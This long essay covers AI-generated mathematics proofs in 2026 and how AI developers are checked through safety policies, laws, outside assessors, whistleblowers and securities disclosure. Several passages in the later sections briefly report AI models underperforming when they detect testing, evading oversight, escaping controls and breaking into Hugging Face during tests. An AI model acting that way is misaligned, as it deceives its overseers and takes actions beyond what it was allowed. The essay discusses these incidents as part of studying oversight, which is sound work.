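In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Language models had struggled with elementary mathematics a year earlier, and Scientific American called the result a dramatic leap. The model gave no answer to one of the six problems, which was also progress because earlier models would often have made up an answer.

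The organisers had reportedly asked AI companies to hold their results until a week after the closing ceremony, so that the students would get the attention first. OpenAI announced its result soon after the ceremony and said an organiser had asked it to wait only until the event ended. The dispute was minor, but it showed that mathematicians cared about how a company announced a result as well as whether it was correct. OpenAI had another reminder of this that October, when its staff mistook published solutions to Erdős problems for new ones.

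On 2 June 2026, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. It began at a conference of about 60 people, and a working group of 16 spent eight months writing it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people signed it. The declaration objected that companies were announcing results in press releases and blog posts "on market timelines", before mathematicians could evaluate them. It warned that models often return other people's ideas without citing them, and that a computer-checked proof can mislead if the code does not match the human version. According to the declaration, students and early-career mathematicians were likely to suffer most.

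A developer could have used the declaration to forecast how mathematicians would respond to a major result. It listed most of the objections they raised that autumn, although it could not show how angry they would be.

OpenAI ran into two of these problems around the start of August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of Astra. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but had not disclosed how many others it had spent that much on without solving (Willison, 2026). Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said publicly that these problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

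### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down under these equations. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set the new model to work on all the open ones.

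About 88 hours later, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Some 10,000 AI agents worked on it in the final stage, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million. That is at least 3,000 times the most OpenAI said it had spent on any of its August problems. Astra took another 17 hours to produce a Lean formalization, a version of the proof that a computer can check step by step. OpenAI published the proof and the formalization on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof shows that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, a point where the smooth description of the flow fails.

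OpenAI published the proof 11 days after training began. It was not releasing a model, so it had fewer dangers to consider than it did with GPT-4, which it spent six months assessing. But it also left almost no time to ask mathematicians how they would like the result announced.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had published their own work hours earlier. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem, and their unusual approach to it, after hearing about their research. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He said OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions. OpenAI has denied using their prompts or proofs. It offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to make him an author of a paper on its own result, but would not include Alpöge because he worked for a competitor.

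OpenAI has confirmed that rumours about other people's work prompted its effort. It is much harder to establish whether that work also shaped the proof. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. That could explain why two teams chose the problem, but not why they chose similar methods. The prompts OpenAI gave its agents would be useful evidence because they would show whether anyone had suggested the approach.

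Mathematicians also found it hard to learn anything from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it did not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Buckmaster called it terribly written, but admitted that his own rushed papers were not very well written either.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But someone who spends weeks studying the paper may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked. In June, the Leiden Declaration had warned about this kind of mismatch.

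### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

They argued that a famous problem is valuable mainly because of what people learn by solving it. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also give students problems to develop their skills. If a company publishes an answer that nobody understands, the problem is no longer open, and mathematicians may never learn what solving it would have taught them. They also complained in the letter that companies rushed to announce solutions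 without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that these objections "will not age well". He pointed out that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, too much for any one mathematician to absorb fully. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

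His example shows that mathematics can cope with proofs too long for one person. But the people who wrote the classification could explain their own parts of it to colleagues. OpenAI might have had nobody who could do the same for a proof its agents had written. Nguyen may still be right in the long run if AI becomes good at explaining its proofs, but that would not have helped the mathematicians trying to read the paper in September.

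The letter had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Tao, one of the 25, regretted that they had not had time to consult other mathematicians as widely as the Leiden group had.

### An independent advisory group

On 21 September, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics. The pace had surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians, and the company had been discussing how to inform the field so that people could prepare. Without a forecast from before the training run, outsiders cannot tell how large the surprise was.

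The announcement did not identify the problems or say when the proofs would appear. A doctoral student two years into a well-known problem, for example, could not tell whether OpenAI had already solved it, which made it hard to decide whether to carry on, switch to something else, or publish partial results at once. By early October, mathematicians were rushing to publish their own AI-assisted work before OpenAI could beat them to it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A list of the problems would have helped the student more than advance notice of unspecified proofs.

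OpenAI's post also introduced a new advisory group, AGMAI. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its nine members include Hairer, who signed the medallists' letter, and Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not.

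The members are unpaid and can give OpenAI unsolicited advice, criticise it in public and advise other AI companies. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) adds that they signed nothing restricting what they say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. But the group cannot make decisions for any company. OpenAI also stated that the group would not advise on how fast the company pursued mathematics internally, although the speed at which companies were solving problems was one of the medallists' main concerns.

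The group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results and received more than 600 replies in about a week. People chose whether to fill in the form, so the replies may overrepresent those with strong opinions. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations, meaning the largest group but not necessarily a majority.

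AGMAI recommended that companies release significant results as soon as possible. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians normally do. If nobody understands the proof, the company should provide extra information and help pay for the work of understanding it. Existing nonprofit institutions should decide how to spend the money, so that AI companies do not direct the research.

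AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. This is consistent with its advice on releasing results. The group would have preferred that companies not produce such proofs in secret, but it did not want them to hide the ones they already had.

### Comparing the October release with the recommendations

On 6 October, a week after AGMAI published its advice, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI's model had also made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8.

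OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations. The table compares them with what the company did.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the model | Called it only an internal frontier model | No |
| Publish the prompts | Left them out | No |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Gave summaries for 10 of the 372 families | For about 3% |
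| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | Formalized about 42% of the main results in Lean | Partly |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, but kept earlier versions public | Partly |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total it had attempted, about 4,000 | Partly |
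| Write clear papers that cite earlier work | Promised to improve these in future releases | Partly |
| Fund work to understand the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes | Promised |
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Said it was important to continue | Refused |

Hindustan Times described OpenAI as accepting all of the group's advice except the recommendation to stop testing. OpenAI openly rejected only that recommendation, but it also left out the prompts and the model's name.

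Some of the gaps are easy to excuse. OpenAI had only a week to respond to the recommendations and was still looking for a repository run by the mathematical community, and AGMAI accepted that formalization could take too long in some cases. Lack of time does not explain the missing prompts, however, which OpenAI must already have had. It may have withheld them to protect its methods from rivals, but if so it could have told readers.

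The prompts matter because OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. A prompt that only states a problem leaves the model to find an approach, while one that suggests a promising method supplies part of the solution. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI released the model and others could replicate the results. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs. Mathematicians can check whether they are correct without knowing the prompt.

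The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure, with exceptions including the work on the Riemann zeta function. A person had also edited that paper to make it easier to read. Readers who knew this would not assume that the most famous result was typical.

The average cost may be the most important figure for working mathematicians. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took thousands of agents and millions of dollars, which the company could afford for only a few problems. A method that needs the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro can be applied to thousands of problems, including the less famous ones that students work on.

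OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) counts the 719 that remained. The 17 withdrawn or revised papers are 2.4% of the original release, but the actual error rate could be higher or lower, because readers had only a day to look for mistakes and some of the revisions merely clarified a condition. The quick withdrawals were good practice, and keeping the earlier versions public let readers see what had changed.

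### Why 9.3% is not a success rate

Dividing the 372 families by the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had the model attempt gives 9.3%. This figure compares what OpenAI published with what was attempted, and doesn't measure the share of problems the model solved.

OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains. The 372 published families of results therefore don't determine the model's success rate on the 4,000 problems. If the model had solved 1,200 problems and OpenAI had left out 828 minor solutions, the rate would be 30%. But some families contain progress on a problem rather than a solution. If 100 families contained only progress and the model had solved nothing else, the rate would be 6.8% (272/4,000). A family can also contain several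 proofs or consequences of one result, so a family is not the same unit as a problem.

Even an exact success rate would depend on which problems OpenAI chose. A model might solve 60% of questions that three specialists had tried for an afternoon, but only 1% of those that a whole field had failed to solve for decades. AGMAI therefore asked how many problems of comparable difficulty the model had failed to solve. If failures were grouped by difficulty, a student could estimate the risk to a particular thesis topic. Disclosing the total of 4,000 is still an improvement on August, when OpenAI reported ten successes without saying how many problems it had tried.

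### How mathematicians responded

Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who had produced the Riemann result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". A researcher at Anthropic called the release the most significant moment in the history of mathematics. That praise is more credible coming from a competitor, though anyone who works on AI has some interest in AI being seen as important.

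Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* described a field split between excitement and fears for peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study. Some people also called for a boycott. The Leiden Declaration had left that option open in June, when it asked mathematicians to consider whether to use some companies' tools at all.

Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) also includes the complaint about unreadable papers. It quotes an expert who found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but thought the paper so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. This is poor evidence against the result, because a weaker model may not be able to follow a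 stronger model's proof, but it shows that readers could not rely on their existing AI tools to judge which papers to trust.

### The Yang–Mills and Riemann proofs

OpenAI announced three more major results on 26 October. One proved the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in any number of dimensions. Another refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems. OpenAI released the AI's output for these two results. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days.

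OpenAI handled its Yang–Mills result differently. Yang–Mills theory is a mathematical framework that physicists use to describe particles and forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving both that the theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis, and that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above that of empty space. OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence, but gave the 1,147-page proof to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it.

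This announcement followed AGMAI's recommendations less closely than the October release did. The proof itself was withheld, so other mathematicians could not check its citations, simplify it or compare it with a Lean version. Hindustan Times reports that leading mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London three days later did not think AI companies were keeping their promises to be more transparent.

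OpenAI announced the result before the committee had finished reading the proof, which weakens any claim it could make to have taken the care mathematicians asked for. The Fields medallists had complained about solutions announced in a rush. Having a committee read a proof before release might prevent another confusing paper, but reading this whole proof at ten pages a day would take almost four months. In the meantime, mathematicians working on the problem know that OpenAI's model has an answer but cannot learn anything from it.

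OpenAI could have kept the result secret until the committee finished, but those mathematicians might then have wasted months on a problem already solved. It could also have published the proof at once, labelled as unreviewed, while the committee worked on a clearer version. Publishing at once fits better with AGMAI's advice, which is to release early and state clearly how far anyone has checked the proof. The quick improvements to the Exponential Time Hypothesis result also support early release, although a proof of more than a thousand pages would probably attract fewer readers and take them longer.

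A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude, followed in November. Mathematicians had a little warning, because OpenAI's October result had shown that AI could make major progress on the problem. Specialists can study a partial result like this while they prepare for a complete one. The October result was a better warning than the 21 September announcement, which did not identify the problems.

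AGMAI addressed its recommendations to every AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, so they apply to Anthropic. Naming Claude partly meets the first recommendation, but readers also need to know the version because each has different abilities. For a single proof, they would also want to know how many attempts it took, what hints the prompts contained, and how much of the argument came from people. These details would help mathematicians judge how soon other famous problems might be solved, and whether people without a large computing budget could solve one in the same way.

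### Whether consulting mathematicians made a difference

The consultation probably changed the October release. In October, unlike in August, OpenAI reported how many problems it had attempted and promised to fund work on understanding the results. But even before AGMAI existed, critics had asked for the number of failures, so OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway. The October release also put proofs on GitHub with Lean versions, but OpenAI had already done that in August.

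There is less sign that the consultation changed the response. Mathematicians complained about unreadable papers in both September and October, and by the end of October they were also complaining about secrecy. The October release got more praise, but the mathematics is a likelier reason than OpenAI's documentation. Nobody can know how people would have reacted without AGMAI.

Before the release, some people feared that AGMAI would serve mainly as publicity. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* suggested that OpenAI might use the group as a public relations shield. Jerome Buzzi made a related objection in a comment on Hairer's post, arguing that OpenAI could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help it meet academic standards, and that its failure to do so suggested it was not interested.

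Hairer conceded that it would be "very naïve" to believe that AI companies would not use the group's statements for publicity, and that they were free to ignore its advice. But he argued that a refusal would have given OpenAI an even easier publicity win, by letting it portray mathematicians as out of touch. He also argued that mathematicians who would not explain how to publish results properly would find it hard to complain when companies did it badly. And because the letter he had signed called on AI companies to address the problem, he thought it would be hypocritical to turn down a chance to talk to them.

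Both sides were partly right. News reports often credited OpenAI with forming the group, though its members had turned down the company's original plan for an advisory board. Engadget reported that the group had confirmed the October breakthroughs, while International Business Times Australia reported that it had not endorsed them. Careless coverage thus suggested an endorsement that AGMAI had never given. But AGMAI also publicly asked OpenAI to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and the company had to refuse in public. A group that existed only to make OpenAI look good would not have made that request publicly.

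## Who checks the developer's decision

The mathematicians who advised OpenAI could ask it to stop testing advanced problems on private models but could not force it to. Other checks have more force. A company's own safety policy may call for a report, the law may set a deadline, an outside assessor may publish a dissenting view, an employee may go to a regulator, and shareholders may sue.

Such a check depends first on access. Suppose Larkfield invites an outside laboratory to test its model on 5 of the company's 20 pumps, and the model can break into 9 of the 20. If the laboratory picks the five at random, there is a 97% chance that the model can break into at least one of them. If Larkfield picks them, it can choose five that the model cannot break into, and the laboratory will find nothing.

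The laboratory also needs enough expertise to notice if the model underperforms when it detects that it is being tested. It needs the right to publish, because otherwise Larkfield could withhold an unfavourable report. Even a published warning may come too late for hospitals unless someone has the power to delay the release. If most of the laboratory's income comes from Larkfield, it has a reason to be lenient regardless of its contract terms.

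### What the companies' own policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July, leaves the final decision about a model to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow internal assessment delays the disclosure.

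Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, describes the trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees who elect most of the directors. The founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

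OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves release decisions to the company's leaders, who can act without the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though the board can reverse their decisions. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it considers them necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

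Both companies' exceptions depend on what their rivals do, so a release by the least careful developer could loosen the rules at the others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, also objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

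Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. An internal governance body must approve a written safety case before the company deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. In the 2025 versions, Google said it aimed to inform governments if a model posed an unmitigated danger to public safety, which is weaker than a promise to inform the public. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page says the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update, welcomes a stronger security standard but calls the new governance section thin.

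None of the three companies lists the likely public response among its criteria for release. Larkfield could adopt any of these policies and follow it exactly without asking whether hospitals would switch off pumps that patients need. But companies have good reason to leave public response out of the release decision, because one that could count public alarm as a harm might use it to justify hiding a dangerous capability. Forecasts of the response are more useful for deciding how and when to tell people.

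The policies are also voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Oxford research institute GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it will not follow. It calls the Risk Reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that other companies may use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than it plans to take alone.

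### What the law requires

Three laws now make parts of these policies mandatory. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

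| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Public documents | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by its release | Similar to California's | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to limit risk |
| Regular reports to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months | Similar to California's | The full framework, and a model report normally due by release |
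| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and applies its strictest rules to them. Larkfield's planned run of 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules but not California's law, even though the model can stop infusion pumps in both places.

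California's statute, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. This makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose what to promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the baseline requirements of California and the EU. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) explained that it keeps the Preparedness Framework separate, for internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. A company could therefore break its more ambitious policy without breaking the law, though California also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

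The EU's code limits this freedom a little. It requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a developer follows this rule, outsiders can always compare its next model with a published risk level.

The rules cover internal models unevenly. California requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. But the developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including a model that evades oversight, and state officials receive the summaries. New York takes the same approach. Under the EU's code, developers should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but the AI Act exempts some research and applies mainly to models on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption means the Act doesn't cover the tests in which AI agents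 escaped.

Whether a developer must report an incident depends heavily on how the rules define one, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Under California's law, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic harm that has already occurred. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's models hurt nobody and broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly a day after it discovered the link to Hugging Face, well within either deadline, but neither deadline would have made it understand the warning signs sooner.

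Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. A fine of 3% of that would be about $1.05 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over escaped agents as soon as December.

No American federal statute imposes similar duties on developers. ETV Bharat notes that President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, but the threat of a federal challenge makes them a less certain check on developers.

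The Federal Trade Commission has used a much older law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

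The commission can compel a company to hand over evidence, which no invited assessor can do. But it usually acts after consumers have relied on a claim. Its power over deception is also strongest against a company that said something false, so it is weaker against a company that made few claims about safety.

### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has nearly the same access inside a developer as an employee. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would work this way, and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

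In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. With four assessors, a problem is less likely to go unnoticed, though it can still fall outside all of their agreed scopes. Under either company's terms, an assessor can warn the public about a release but has no announced power to stop it.

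The assessors also differ in how independent they are. METR does not charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a commercial company partly owned by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. That gives Goodfire little reason to flatter OpenAI, but OpenAI might reasonably want to limit what Goodfire sees.

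An earlier review by METR shows what access can add. In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2". The report included Claude's own review of part of the assessment, which provided little independent scrutiny. METR read a private version of the report.

The main dispute concerned Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double its earlier pace, largely because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. In its example, if developers normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81 (9²) in a year.

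Anthropic told the public that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private report that the factor was 1.97. In the paper's example, a factor of 1.97 means a yearly increase of 76 times (9^1.97), which is very close to Anthropic's warning threshold, while a factor of 1.3 would mean an increase of only 17 times. Anthropic's wording would be accurate in both cases, so public readers could not tell whether the company was close to the threshold.

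METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading her colleagues' wider study of Anthropic, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

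Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement keeps readers from mistaking a redacted report for a complete one, though it doesn't let them check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and could show other companies how to go faster.

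His second reason is strong for details of training methods, but weaker for an overall figure such as 1.97, because a rival would learn almost nothing from the figure about how to match it. METR's published calculation shows that Anthropic could have given a more informative number in August without revealing its methods.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review whenever a Risk Report on a model that crosses this threshold leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would need. Reviewers receive the private version, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They cannot have a financial interest in the company or depend on it entirely for their income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can also request a review itself, so someone other than the chief executive can start one. The review does not have to finish before the model's release.

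### Employees who speak up

Employees can see problems that fall outside an assessor's agreed scope. The anonymous staff Mills interviewed in November feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Whether the law protects employees who speak up depends on their job, what they disclose and whom they tell.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports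 of illegal conduct. Neither law reliably protects someone who takes a concern about an unreleased model directly to a journalist.

European protection is broader in one respect. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They can protect an employee who goes public if officials fail to act in time, or if the employee has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

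Private contracts can discourage people from speaking up even when the law would protect them. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then released former employees from those terms. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the report concerns the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member.

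Anthropic (2026) added in March that employees could also make informal inquiries about a possible breach, since someone who notices a strange result may not be ready to accuse a colleague. But an employee can only report a misleading Risk Report after seeing what it leaves out. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 people, or about 4% of its roughly 5,300 employees. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can compare the full version with the public one.

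### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 and 10 November, and went public later in November. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading prospectus, and the company can be liable even if it did not intend to mislead them. Zinner compares the three versions of one paragraph, which show what Anthropic disclosed when it faced that legal risk.

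| Version | Anthropic's statement about faster AI development |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and no current model exceeded its threshold |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards, and might soon meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

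The change of 2 November recast a possible problem as one that had already happened. This matters legally because, in a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that investors could be misled by a warning that presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred. There is no public evidence that this precedent prompted Anthropic's change, but a company facing such lawsuits has a strong reason to make it.

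The change of 10 November came five days after METR's review. Playtech's Romanian report *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* also describes the change as a reassessment of what future systems might do rather than a sign of a new discovery. The day before the change, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's policy allows it to act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

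A developer that acts on a forecast doesn't have to wait for benchmark scores that arrive after the research has already sped up. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, or how fast it expected progress to become and when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law helped make an important safety judgement public, but in a document that few people outside finance would read.

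Investors may also treat the same judgement as good news. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan involves using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Investors may therefore see progress when a model reaches a threshold that the safety policy treats as a warning. When a danger is also evidence of a strong product, overstating it is legally risky too. In 2024, two investment advisers paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

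The prospectus also covers public reaction, which Anthropic's safety policy leaves out of its release criteria. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's AI could cause "public backlash" and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The prospectus includes this risk because it could reduce the value of the shares. That gives the company a reason to forecast a backlash against itself, but not to work out whether hospitals will be ready.

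A listed company must generally disclose what securities rules specifically require, and it must not make its other statements misleading by leaving something out. It does not have to announce every important discovery at once. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and its size. If Larkfield sees a 25% chance that hospitals will suspend contracts worth $20 million, the expected loss is $5 million, which would be minor for a company with annual revenue of $2 billion but probably material for one with revenue of $50 million.

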